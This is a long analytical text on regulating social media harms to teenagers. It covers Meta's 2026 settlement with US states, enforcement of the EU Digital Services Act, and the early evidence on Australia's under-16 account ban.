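Teenagers can't switch off the time limit or the night-time block, but their parents can. These limits are therefore stronger than those in the Carleton University experiments, which most participants broke. The order also silences notifications to teenagers by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. It bans filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and requires Meta to answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

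Meta must also hide the number of likes from teenagers by default, which revives its earlier Project Daisy experiment. According to the newsletter Platformer, the states alleged that Meta had estimated hiding likes would cost it 1 per cent of its advertising revenue, and had then declined to make the setting the default. One per cent was about $840 million in 2020. If the allegation is right, Meta had little reason at the time to expect that rejecting the safer design would cost it as much as adopting it.

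These rules work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. Within a year it must have a system that separates children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy, using age assurance, which means any method of checking or estimating age. Even a good system will make many mistakes. A Utah law that a court has blocked would require 95 per cent accuracy, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If a system with that accuracy sorted 100 teenagers and 900 adults, it would correctly identify 95 of the teenagers but also label 45 adults as teenagers. Almost a third of the people it restricted would then be adults, who may have to show a document or their face to get their accounts back.

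An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and staff communications, and can take concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies platforms, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. If he is right, parents and most researchers will have to trust the attorneys general to spot a failure. But the agreement also creates a research foundation that will receive data from consenting users, which might help outsiders measure the results.

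### What the judgment leaves alone

The agreement leaves infinite scroll in place, as Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix. Teenagers can choose a newest-first feed and turn off autoplay, and parents can make either choice for them, but the ranked feed remains the default. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objects that the agreement relies on parents to supervise the use of a product that Meta could have made safer. Her objection applies most to the feed, which changes only if a teenager or parent changes it, and least to the time limits, which take effect unless a parent intervenes.

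Two hours a day is also a generous allowance. It adds up to 730 hours a year, and a teenager who spends 90 minutes a day on Instagram and three hours on TikTok will never reach it, because the time on TikTok doesn't count. Those who do reach it can open another app. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) uses this argument to call for extending the restrictions to TikTok and YouTube. The argument serves Meta's interests, since it would otherwise lose teenagers to those rivals, but the evidence supports it. In the 2020 experiment with Meta, adults who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps.

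The night-time rules may do more good than the daily limit. Lost sleep is one of the better-supported ways that social media causes harm, and a midnight block protects sleep even if a teenager has used the app for only ten minutes that day. But the teenager could still watch YouTube until 3 a.m. Nobody has tested this set of restrictions in an experiment, and because Meta settled before a verdict, the states never had to show that the restrictions would work.

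### What $17 billion means to Meta

The guaranteed $12 billion is about 6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. The company will pay it over ten years, an average of $1.2 billion a year, or a little over two days' revenue. Even the full $17.1 billion would be 8.5 per cent of one year's revenue, a slightly smaller share than the FTC's 2019 privacy penalty, which did not stop Facebook's business from growing.

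The real cost of the guaranteed payments is even lower. Paying $1.2 billion a year for ten years is worth roughly $10 billion today at an interest rate of 5 per cent. The states must also identify at least half of what Meta pays as restitution and remediation, according to the trade publication PPC Land. American tax law generally lets companies deduct such payments, but not fines. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, deducting $6 billion would save Meta about $1.3 billion.

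These sums are too small to threaten Meta's business, but the settlement could still have a deterrent effect. Meta also has to accept fewer hours of teenagers' attention, which it sells to advertisers, and it still faces lawsuits from individuals and school districts, whose claims the states could not settle. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to stop the losses from its many addiction lawsuits and predicted that it would fail.

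### Paying states to bind competitors

The states receive about $5 billion of the settlement only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent restrictions and comparable payments, whether through settlements, new laws or verified voluntary commitments. The condition can also fail later if a similar new app has at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row.

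Meta promises more money and stricter limits if other companies join in, and it may be paying to avoid a competitive disadvantage. A daily limit of one hour on Instagram would be costly for Meta if TikTok had none, but much less costly if every platform had the same limit. If the restrictions do protect teenagers, spreading them to other platforms would also help teenagers, so Meta's motive doesn't make the clause a bad one.

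In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Daphne Keller (2026), a legal scholar who specialises in platform regulation, objects to the clause's effect on the states. She calls the extra payment a bounty for imposing specific rules on a company's competitors. The 51 attorneys general will receive an average of about $235 million each, or about $333 million if the condition is met. An official deciding whether to sue TikTok should be asking whether it broke the law, but the extra money, nearly $100 million for the average state, is a reason to want the answer to be yes.

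TikTok's settlement with Alabama in September 2026 adds a second incentive. Alabama receives $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million, more than 60 per cent of the total, if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Alabama also joined the Meta settlement, so it stands to gain from Meta if TikTok and Meta's other rivals accept restrictions. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments fairly weak compared with Meta's, although some of the wording is identical. A state that wanted the money quickly might accept weaker protections for teenagers than it could have negotiated.

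Keller says she has found no precedent for Meta's clause. The 1998 tobacco settlement came close. A state could lose part of its settlement payment if the cigarette makers that had signed lost sales to those that had not, unless the state enforced a law requiring the non-signers to pay into a fund. This gave states a financial reason to control the signers' competitors. But legislatures passed those laws in public, whereas attorneys general can negotiate with TikTok or YouTube in private.

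She also objects more broadly that settlements let governments obtain restrictions that the First Amendment would forbid them to impose. The agreements give affected users, including teenagers, no meaningful chance to object. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that other critics share the constitutional worry. Meta is free to limit its own service and to give up its right to argue that its feed is speech, but it can't give up a teenager's right to read lawful material at one in the morning. The courts haven't settled whether a state violates that right by threatening a company until it agrees to a block. The objection is more serious for the rivals' clause, which would put states under financial pressure to restrict companies that haven't agreed to any restrictions.

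### Whether the courts did what Congress could not

Supporters of the lawsuits see the settlement as proof that liability works. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta gave in because of damaging evidence at the trial and a pending California bill, and that "the prospect of paying real money works". The timing fits his explanation, since Meta had known about many of the complaints for years but agreed to the strictest limits eight days after it first faced the states' jury. The agreement also contains several measures that the Kids Online Safety Act was meant to introduce, including protective defaults and curbs on features that prolong use.

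A statute would have applied to every large platform from the same date. The states took nearly five years from the start of their investigation to bind one company, and they still have to pursue the others separately. With a statute, legislators would also have had to defend the two-hour limit in public, and courts could have reviewed it. But for teenagers in 2026, the alternative to this settlement was no federal rule, and a flawed order that parents can override seems better than that.

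Campaigners and journalists (e.g. Fortune, 2026) have compared the lawsuits with those against tobacco companies. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) calls the Meta deal the largest state consumer-protection settlement with a single company outside the tobacco agreements of the 1990s. In both sets of lawsuits, internal documents helped plaintiffs show what companies knew, and the states succeeded after Congress had done little for years. The 1998 tobacco settlement was much larger than Meta's, at about $206 billion over 25 years, or about $8 billion a year.

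The 1998 tobacco settlement came 34 years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, when nobody could seriously deny that cigarettes caused cancer. The case against social media rests on much weaker evidence, and teenagers get some benefit from using it. Settling the lawsuits before it is clear whether social media causes the alleged harm is faster, but carries a greater risk of choosing the wrong remedy.

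The tobacco payments themselves discouraged smoking, because manufacturers raised cigarette prices to cover them. Instagram is free, so Meta's payments won't deter anyone from using it. Any benefit has to come from the product changes or from how the states spend the money. States used most of their tobacco settlement money for purposes other than preventing smoking, which is a discouraging precedent. PPC Land notes that the Meta agreement lists permitted uses, such as crisis helplines for young people, but doesn't require any of them. California has earmarked much of its share for young people's mental health, but its legislature and governor will make the final decision.

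### The dates for the lawsuits

The first public warnings about addictive design came in 2017, when Twenge's article appeared and Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said that its founders had knowingly exploited a "vulnerability in human psychology". The response lag to a binding rule was about nine years for Meta, and the two later lags have not ended. Meta's first payment was due by 26 September 2026 and its next is due in January 2027. California's attorney general promised the product changes within months, and the age-assurance system is due by about August 2027.

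| Platform and place | First public warning | Binding rule | Change in the product | Measured fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 47 states | 2017 | August 2026 | Due in stages, with age assurance by about August 2027 | Not established |
| Facebook and Instagram, Texas | 2017 | Settlement announced in August 2026 | Similar limits agreed | Not established |
| TikTok, Alabama | 2017 | Settlement in September 2026 | Weaker commitments than Meta's | Not established |

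## The European Union's Digital Services Act

American states had to sue Meta to obtain limits that no federal statute imposed, whereas the European Union began with a statute. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to look for and reduce the harms their services cause, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can fine those that fail to do so. By early December 2026, the Commission had imposed three fines under the Act, totaling €870 million. Only the smallest was against a social network, X, and it was for poor transparency and a misleading badge rather than harm caused by its feed.

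### Complaints, codes and the German law

The EU's counterpart to Section 230 was the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. It protected services from liability for material they stored for users, as long as they did not know the material was illegal. Once a service knew, it had to act quickly or risk losing that protection, which is roughly the rule Kenneth Zeran's lawyers had asked for in the United States. The directive also barred governments from making services monitor everything their users posted. It did not specify how fast a service had to respond to a complaint, or what users could do if a service wrongly removed their posts.

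The Commission first tried voluntary codes. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised to review most complaints about illegal hate speech within 24 hours, and a code on disinformation followed in 2018. Nobody could fine a company for breaking either code. Twitter left the disinformation code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company.

Germany acted sooner. Its justice minister complained publicly about hate speech on Facebook in 2015, and in June 2017 its parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, usually called NetzDG. From January 2018, social networks with more than 2 million users in Germany had to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within a week. Fines could reach €50 million. Critics expected mass deletion, because companies could be fined for repeatedly leaving illegal posts up but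 not for removing lawful ones.

Facebook's first report under Germany's NetzDG law showed little sign of excessive removals. In the first half of 2018, people used the NetzDG form to complain about 1,704 posts, and Facebook removed 362. But the form was hard to find, and the report left out the many more posts that Facebook removed under its own rules. In 2019 the German authorities fined the company €2 million for under-reporting complaints. France tried a similar law in 2020, but its Constitutional Council struck down the 24-hour removal deadline because it would have encouraged platforms to delete lawful speech.

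### From proposal to first duties

The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act on 15 December 2020, partly to stop each country from writing its own version. The European Parliament and the member governments agreed on the main terms in April 2022, and the Act became law that October, 22 months after the proposal.

The Act's strictest duties apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Commission named the first 17 such platforms, along with two search engines, on 25 April 2023 (Lacourt, *DSA*, 2023). They had four months to comply and submit a first risk assessment, so their duties began in late August 2023 (Reed Smith, a law firm, *D(SA)-Day for VLOPs and VLOSEs*). The Act has applied in full, including to smaller services, since 17 February 2024.

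Size alone triggers these duties, so the Commission does not have to show that a service has done any harm. Several companies have challenged their listing in court. The retailers Zalando and Amazon lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed, according to the law professor Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, the game platform Roblox and ChatGPT to the list.

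### What the largest platforms must do

The Act keeps the old liability shield and the ban on general monitoring, and it leaves other laws to define what is illegal, according to a Commission text that Kurzy.cz reprinted as *Digital Services Act (Questions and Answers)*. It regulates how platforms behave. All platforms except those run by the smallest firms must tell users why their posts were removed and let them appeal. Article 25 bans deceptive design, Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their ranking, and Article 28 requires a high level of safety for minors and bans advertising to them based on profiling.

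The largest platforms have extra duties, starting with Article 34, which requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect. These risks include the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and users' mental well-being. Platforms must examine how their recommender systems affect each risk.

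Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. The company chooses the measures but must be able to defend the result. In the earlier example of the parking complaint, a company evaded a ban on counting comments by counting how long people lingered over a post. Article 35 closes that loophole in principle, because the company must reduce the risk whichever signals its formula uses. The regulator therefore has to find out whether the risk has fallen, which is much harder than checking whether a company has deleted a term from its formula.

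Article 37 requires the platform to pay for an independent audit each year and answer the auditor's recommendations within a month. Under Article 39, it must keep a searchable public archive of the advertisements it shows. Its other duties include running an independent compliance department and paying an annual fee towards the cost of its supervision.

Article 38 requires every recommender system to have at least one option that is not based on profiling. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok introduced such feeds in August 2023. The option doesn't have to be the default, and companies can make it tedious to use. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Meta's apps kept returning users to the profiled feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled in the group's favor and ordered Meta to remember users' choice. Meta appealed. The experiment on X's feed suggested that even a lasting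 choice may not undo the effects of ranking.

A breach can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be about $12 billion, roughly the amount its American settlement guarantees the states. A company that ignores a decision also risks daily penalties. Peers notes that a ban is possible only in extreme cases, essentially when a platform refuses to remove illegal content, and only with a court's involvement.

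### A legal right to platform data

Article 40 gives researchers a right to data that they could previously get only with a company's permission. Qualifying researchers apply to the platform for public material, such as posts and their view counts. They apply to a regulator for internal records, such as which videos the software recommended to whom. That regulator is in the country where the platform has its European base, which is Ireland for Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

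Researchers could not use their right to internal data until 29 October 2025, nearly three years after the Act came into force, because the Commission finished the detailed rules only that July. They had been legally entitled to public data since August 2023, but in October 2025 the Commission said it suspected that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok were imposing burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

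Article 40 lets researchers request records a platform already has, including the results of past tests, but they can't require it to run new experiments, such as showing several thousand teenagers a different feed for three months. Researchers studying cause and effect will therefore still depend on what companies choose to test, or on workarounds such as browser extensions.

### One case from start to finish

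The case against X has gone further than any other against a social network. The dates here come from the European Commission's public enforcement register. On 12 October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Commission sent X a request for information. A false or incomplete answer to such a request can bring a fine of up to 1 per cent of a company's turnover. On 18 December the Commission opened formal proceedings, which allowed it to order interim measures and to work towards a decision.

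On 12 July 2024 the Commission issued preliminary findings, a formal statement that it suspects a breach. Before any decision or fine, the company can read the investigation file and reply in writing. It can also try to end the case by offering binding commitments, which work much like a settlement.

X did not settle, and on 5 December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for three breaches. Twitter had given blue checkmarks to accounts whose identity it had confirmed, but X sold them to anyone, a practice that *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2025) calls deceptive. The other two breaches were an inadequate advertising archive and a failure to give researchers proper access to public data. Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that the Commission based the amount on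 the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches.

Besides imposing a fine, the decision set deadlines. X had 60 working days to explain how it would correct the checkmark, and 90 to submit an action plan for the archive and data access. On 15 June 2026 the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its provisions for an audit. The Commission still accepted it a month later, after clarifying several points that X must take into account, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X promised faster searches of its advertisements and free data for eligible researchers, and agreed to let those researchers collect public posts automatically. It has until about mid-January 2027 to make these changes, which an outside auditor will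 then check.

If X meets the deadline, researchers will have waited almost three and a half years for access that the Act had required since August 2023. AFP's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) reported that Musk and X have also asked the General Court to annul the fine, and the case is pending. The original investigation also covered illegal content, but the register showed no finding on it by November 2026. In January 2026 the Commission opened a further investigation into X's recommender systems and its chatbot, Grok.

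### Every final outcome so far

The Commission has closed few cases. The list below includes every fine, set of binding commitments and accepted action plan up to early December 2026.

| Date | Company | Outcome | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2024 | TikTok | Binding commitments | Rewards for watching videos |
| 18 June 2025 | AliExpress | Binding commitments | Illegal products; transparency of advertisements and recommendations |
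| 5 December 2025 | TikTok | Binding commitments | Advertising archive |
| 5 December 2025 | X | €120 million fine | Checkmark, advertising archive, researchers' data |
| 28 May 2026 | Temu | €200 million fine | Assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| 15 July 2026 | X | Action plan accepted | Advertising archive, researchers' data |
| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million fine | Counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products |
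| 26 October 2026 | Temu | Action plan accepted | Remedies for the breach found in May |

The two online shops account for €750 million of the €870 million. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) describes the July penalty as the largest under the Act. It came 13 months after AliExpress gave binding commitments, so commitments on some points do not protect a company from a fine on others.

Shops may have come first because their harms are easier to prove. Investigators in the Temu case relied on a mystery shopping exercise, according to *The Commission takes the lead* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Many of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys were dangerous. There is no similar test for whether a feed makes a 14-year-old unhappy.

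### The cases about feeds, children and scams

The cases closest to the complaints about social media are still at the preliminary stage. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of its addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. TikTok called this an "entirely meritless depiction" of its platform. On 10 July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram, naming much the same features, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). In April it had preliminarily found that Meta was failing to keep children under 13 off both platforms.

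The preliminary findings against TikTok on 6 November concern what its main feed recommends. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed shows, and the Commission thinks this can trap people in "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Hundreds of these videos together may be harmful even if each one is harmless and within TikTok's rules. Officials said that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking before, and that they knew of no such action anywhere else (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

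On 3 December the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to deal with scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, millions of which had been seen billions of times in the EU. Some used AI to make public figures appear to recommend an investment. According to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers' identities, make it easier to report many advertisements at once, and share early warnings with banks. This case may be the best test of whether the Act can reduce a social media harm, because stolen money is easy to count, unlike the effect of a feed on mood.

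### Slow cases and vague reports

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described the Commission's enforcement as "swift and decisive" in a 2025 reply to a Parliamentary question. The first fine came that December. The dates are hard to reconcile with her description. In February 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok that covered rabbit holes, and it took almost 33 months to state its suspicions formally. In the proceedings it opened against Meta in April 2024, it took about 26 months to do so for addictive design and about 31 for scam advertisements.

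The companies can then respond. Of the three cases that ended in fines, Temu's took another 10 months, AliExpress's 13 and X's 17. If the case about scam advertisements moves at a similar pace, a decision will come between October 2027 and May 2028, and a court challenge could follow.

Some of this time protects the companies' right to defend themselves, and a rushed decision would achieve little if a court annulled it. Comparison with the United States also weakens the criticism that the Commission is slow. The Commission took two years from opening a case against X to reaching a decision, while the American states took nearly five from starting to investigate Meta to binding it with an order. But the American order set hours and dates for changes to teenagers' accounts, and the Commission has not yet issued a final decision that changes the main feed of any social network.

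The risk reports are a weaker part of the system. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok's report for 2025 gives a single set of ratings to "Online Engagement Risks", a category that includes overuse, dangerous challenges, social comparison and repeated exposure to similar videos. TikTok rates the category's severity as medium-high and its probability as likely, and concludes that its safeguards reduce the overall risk from medium-high to medium. A reader can't tell how dangerous the company thinks rabbit holes are, or whether they are worse for a 14-year-old than for an adult.

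TikTok's main safeguard is software that spaces out similar videos, but TikTok does not say in the report how much repetition it allows. To support the medium rating, it counts the videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. That count does not measure repetition among videos that follow the rules. For example, two users could each watch 100 permitted videos in an evening, with 5 about loneliness for the first user and 60 for the second. The removal count would be zero for both, though only the second user is in a rabbit hole. Isola adds that TikTok measures its tools for users by how many people adopted them, not by whether they worked.

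The Commission also seems to doubt the quality of such reports. It called Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", and it fined Temu largely because its assessment relied on general information about online shopping. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, interprets these cases as a sign that platforms can no longer judge their own risk assessments. That is a reasonable reading of the Temu fine, but it is not yet established for social networks, because no final decision has rejected one of their assessments.

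### What supporters can point to

The strongest evidence that the Act works comes from cases that ended without a fine. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app rewarded users with points for watching and liking videos. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards while it investigated. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. The case closed on 5 August, 105 days after it opened, when TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently (Cullen International, 2024).

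LinkedIn conceded even sooner, before the Commission had opened a formal case. In March 2024 the Commission asked LinkedIn whether advertisers could target people by sensitive characteristics inferred from their membership of its groups. By 7 June LinkedIn had announced that it would end this kind of targeting in the EU.

However, both were peripheral products, and the Act has so far worked fastest where the company had least to lose. TikTok could abandon a new app in two countries with little effect on its business, but its main feed is nearly all of that business. The Commission can also order interim measures against the main feed, but has not done so.

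A permanent regulator also gives people somewhere to take complaints. In September 2025, after a request from an anti-smoking foundation, the Dutch regulator began to investigate whether Snapchat was doing enough to stop the sale of vapes to minors. Within seven months that inquiry had become part of an EU-wide case about children's safety on Snapchat. An American charity with the same worry would have had to find a plaintiff or an interested attorney general. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, called the fine on X proof that the law could be enforced despite political pressure in *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025).

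### Whether the Act chills speech

Free-speech critics object to the breadth of Article 34. In theory, a platform can remove illegal posts and leave lawful ones up, but it can hardly reduce "negative effects on civic discourse" without making some lawful opinions harder to find. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee argued in a 2025 report that the Act also leads companies to restrict what Americans say, because companies prefer one set of rules for the whole world.

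The critics' best example is a public letter from Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the Act. In August 2024, hours before Musk was due to interview Donald Trump on X, Breton reminded him of the platform's legal duties. The Commission said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording. Breton resigned the next month, but a company that received such a letter could reasonably conclude that a regulator with the power to fine it was watching a political interview.

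The decisions are more reassuring, since none of the three fines punished a platform for leaving up lawful speech. They concerned a badge, an archive, researchers' access and illegal goods. The Act also lists freedom of expression among the rights a platform must protect, and gives users a right to appeal, which NetzDG originally lacked. But companies may remove more than they need to without facing a case, so the lack of such fines doesn't rule out a chilling effect, the size of which nobody has measured.

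### Pressure from Washington

The American government has gone beyond criticizing the Act. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the fine on X, the State Department barred Breton and four European campaigners, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, from the United States. On 21 July 2026, members of Congress urged President Trump to open a trade investigation into the Act and its sister law on competition, the Digital Markets Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Three days later he announced one (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

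The immediate cause of the US investigation was an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act. The investigation uses Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs on goods unrelated to the dispute. An expert quoted by the Chinese business outlet Yicai warned that European exporters outside the technology industry could end up paying for the regulation of American platforms (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*).

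In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in the General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the department accused the Commission of trying to reach American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission's register lists an Irish company as the provider of X in the EU, but that does not settle how far the Commission can pursue the company's American owners.

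The charge that the Act singles out American companies is weak. By Peers's count, nearly half of the companies on the Commission's list are not American, and the two Chinese-founded shops have received 86 per cent of the fines by value. It is harder to judge whether the pressure has slowed the Commission. It issued new preliminary findings against Meta in December, after the tariff threat, so it has not stopped enforcing the Act. But X is the only American company it has fined under the Act. The main test will be whether it turns the findings against Meta into a decision.

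### Whether any harm fell

The best evidence that a law like the Digital Services Act reduced harm comes from NetzDG, its German predecessor. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) compared German towns where far-right Facebook use was common with towns where it was rarer, before and after NetzDG took effect. Posts became less hateful, and anti-refugee hate crimes fell by about 1 per cent for every standard deviation of far-right Facebook use in a town. The effect was small, and the comparison assumes that crime in the two kinds of town would have followed the same trend without the law. Still, the study links a binding rule to a fall in violence, and there is no such evidence yet for the American laws or settlements.

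No comparable study exists for the Digital Services Act, and the early signs on fraud are poor. The Commission says the risk from scam advertisements stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk reports. Meta removes huge numbers of these advertisements, but users can lose just as much money if new scams appear as fast as Meta removes old ones.

To measure how a change to feeds affects teenagers' mental health, researchers would need to compare similar teenagers with and without the change. The Act took effect in every EU country at once, so researchers can't compare member states with and without it, and the default feeds have not changed much anyway. The Act sets no numerical target for any harm. It requires the Commission to evaluate the whole law by November 2027, but researchers could not get the internal data that would help evaluate it until late 2025.

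### The dates for European regulation

The delay for teenagers again starts with Twenge's 2017 article. The delay for scam advertisements starts no later than April 2018, when Martin Lewis, a British consumer journalist, announced that he was suing Facebook over fraudulent advertisements that used his face.

| Harm | First public warning | Binding rule | Change in the product | Measured fall in harm |
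|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in Germany | 2015 at the latest | June 2017, with duties from January 2018 | From January 2018 | From 2018, a small fall in one study |
| Harm to teenagers from feeds | 2017 | October 2022, with duties from August 2023 | August 2023 for an optional feed without profiling; default feeds still under investigation | Not established |
| Scam advertisements | April 2018 at the latest | October 2022, with duties from August 2023 | Inadequate, in the Commission's preliminary view | None; risk largely unchanged over four reports |
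| Rewards for watching TikTok Lite | April 2024 | Already in force | April 2024, permanent from August 2024 | Not measured |

The EU's binding duties took effect about six years after the warning about teenagers and three years before the American states bound Meta. TikTok Lite is the only case where the rule came before the product. TikTok suspended the app's rewards within a week of the Commission's first public questions.

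## Australia's under-16 account ban and Britain's Online Safety Act

Australia told ten of the largest platforms to stop giving accounts to anyone under 16, whereas the European Union asked the largest platforms to make their services safer for children and let them choose how. Australia's Parliament passed the law in about a week and gave platforms a year to prepare. Britain had been working on a broader duty of care since 2019, and its rules for children took effect less than five months before Australia's ban.

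### A law passed in eight days

The idea reached Australia's national government from South Australia, whose premier, Peter Malinauskas, took it up after his wife read Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*. In September 2024 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a national minimum age. The government introduced its bill on 21 November and gave the public about a day to comment. Parliament passed it on 29 November. *Adding to failure* (Kampmark, 2026), a hostile commentary on the law, complains that hardly anyone consulted young people.

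The Australian government could move this fast partly because it already had a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (usually called eSafety), which it had created in 2015. It enacted the ban by amending an existing online safety law.

The Australian Act requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, but doesn't say which steps or name a technology. eSafety added some detail in guidance published in September 2025. Platforms had to find and remove existing accounts, stop children from opening new ones, deal with workarounds and let wrongly removed users appeal. They could no longer rely on users to state their own age, which eSafety (2025) had found was the only age check many services made on new users. A platform may ask for government identification only if it also offers another method. Children and parents face no penalty.

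Australia's law covers services if a significant purpose is to let users interact and post. eSafety judged that Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube met this test. Messaging apps and online games are exempt. Companies assess their own services, and a court settles any dispute. The law restricts only accounts, so YouTube can still legally show videos to a 14-year-old who isn't logged in.

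### How platforms estimate age

To check a user's age, a platform can inspect an identity document, estimate age from a face or voice, or infer it from account data, such as the age of the account, the ages of the user's friends and the birthday messages they send. Documents are the most accurate method, but many teenagers don't have one to hand, and that doesn't prove they are under 16.

Face scans are least reliable at separating users just under 16 from those just over it, which is the distinction Australia's ban depends on. Suppose a scanner's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 months. With the cut-off at 16, it would let through only about 2 per cent of 13-year-olds, but more than a third of those aged fifteen and a half. It would also reject more than a third of those aged sixteen and a half, who are entitled to an account. Raising the cut-off to 18 would let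 through only about 5 per cent of the fifteen-and-a-half-year-olds, but three-quarters of 17-year-olds would then have to prove their age some other way. Better software would reduce both errors, whereas moving the cut-off reduces one and increases the other.

### The first three months

Meta began deactivating about 500,000 accounts less than a week before the ban took effect on 10 December 2025, according to the news agency AAP. *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), from the regulator eSafety, reports that platforms restricted 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December. The number of children who lost access could be lower, because one child may have had several accounts or opened another the next day.

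eSafety surveyed more than 4,000 families just before the ban and went back to some of them in March and April 2026. Its first report covers 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents, according to Internet Retailing. The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports a much smaller fall in any use, with or without an account.

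| Measure | Before the ban | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10–15 with an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children aged 10–15 using any platform | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who agreed that most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The survey had no comparison group of children outside the ban. Children usually get more accounts as they get older, so the fall may understate the law's effect. But some children may not have reported accounts they knew they weren't supposed to have, which would overstate the effect.

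In eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age (50.2 per cent). A further 18.2 per cent said the platform had guessed their age wrongly, and 37.1 per cent had listed their age as 16 or over. eSafety blames the platforms for not applying effective checks. That seems largely right, but the first two answers may overlap, because a platform that estimates age in the background has no reason to ask a child it has mistaken for an adult to confirm their age.

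### The study in the BMJ

Researchers at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales ran the other early evaluation, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), published in the medical journal *The BMJ*. They followed 408 adolescents who were between 12 and 16 when the ban began. Their main test compared those just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be similar except that the ban covers only the younger one, so if it worked, social media use should jump at the sixteenth birthday.

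The study found no clear jump, but it was likely to miss a modest one because the team had planned the sample to detect a difference of 45 percentage points. The analysis of daily use relied on 49 adolescents below the threshold and 38 above it. The estimated difference was 5 points, and the plausible range extended more than 80 points in either direction.

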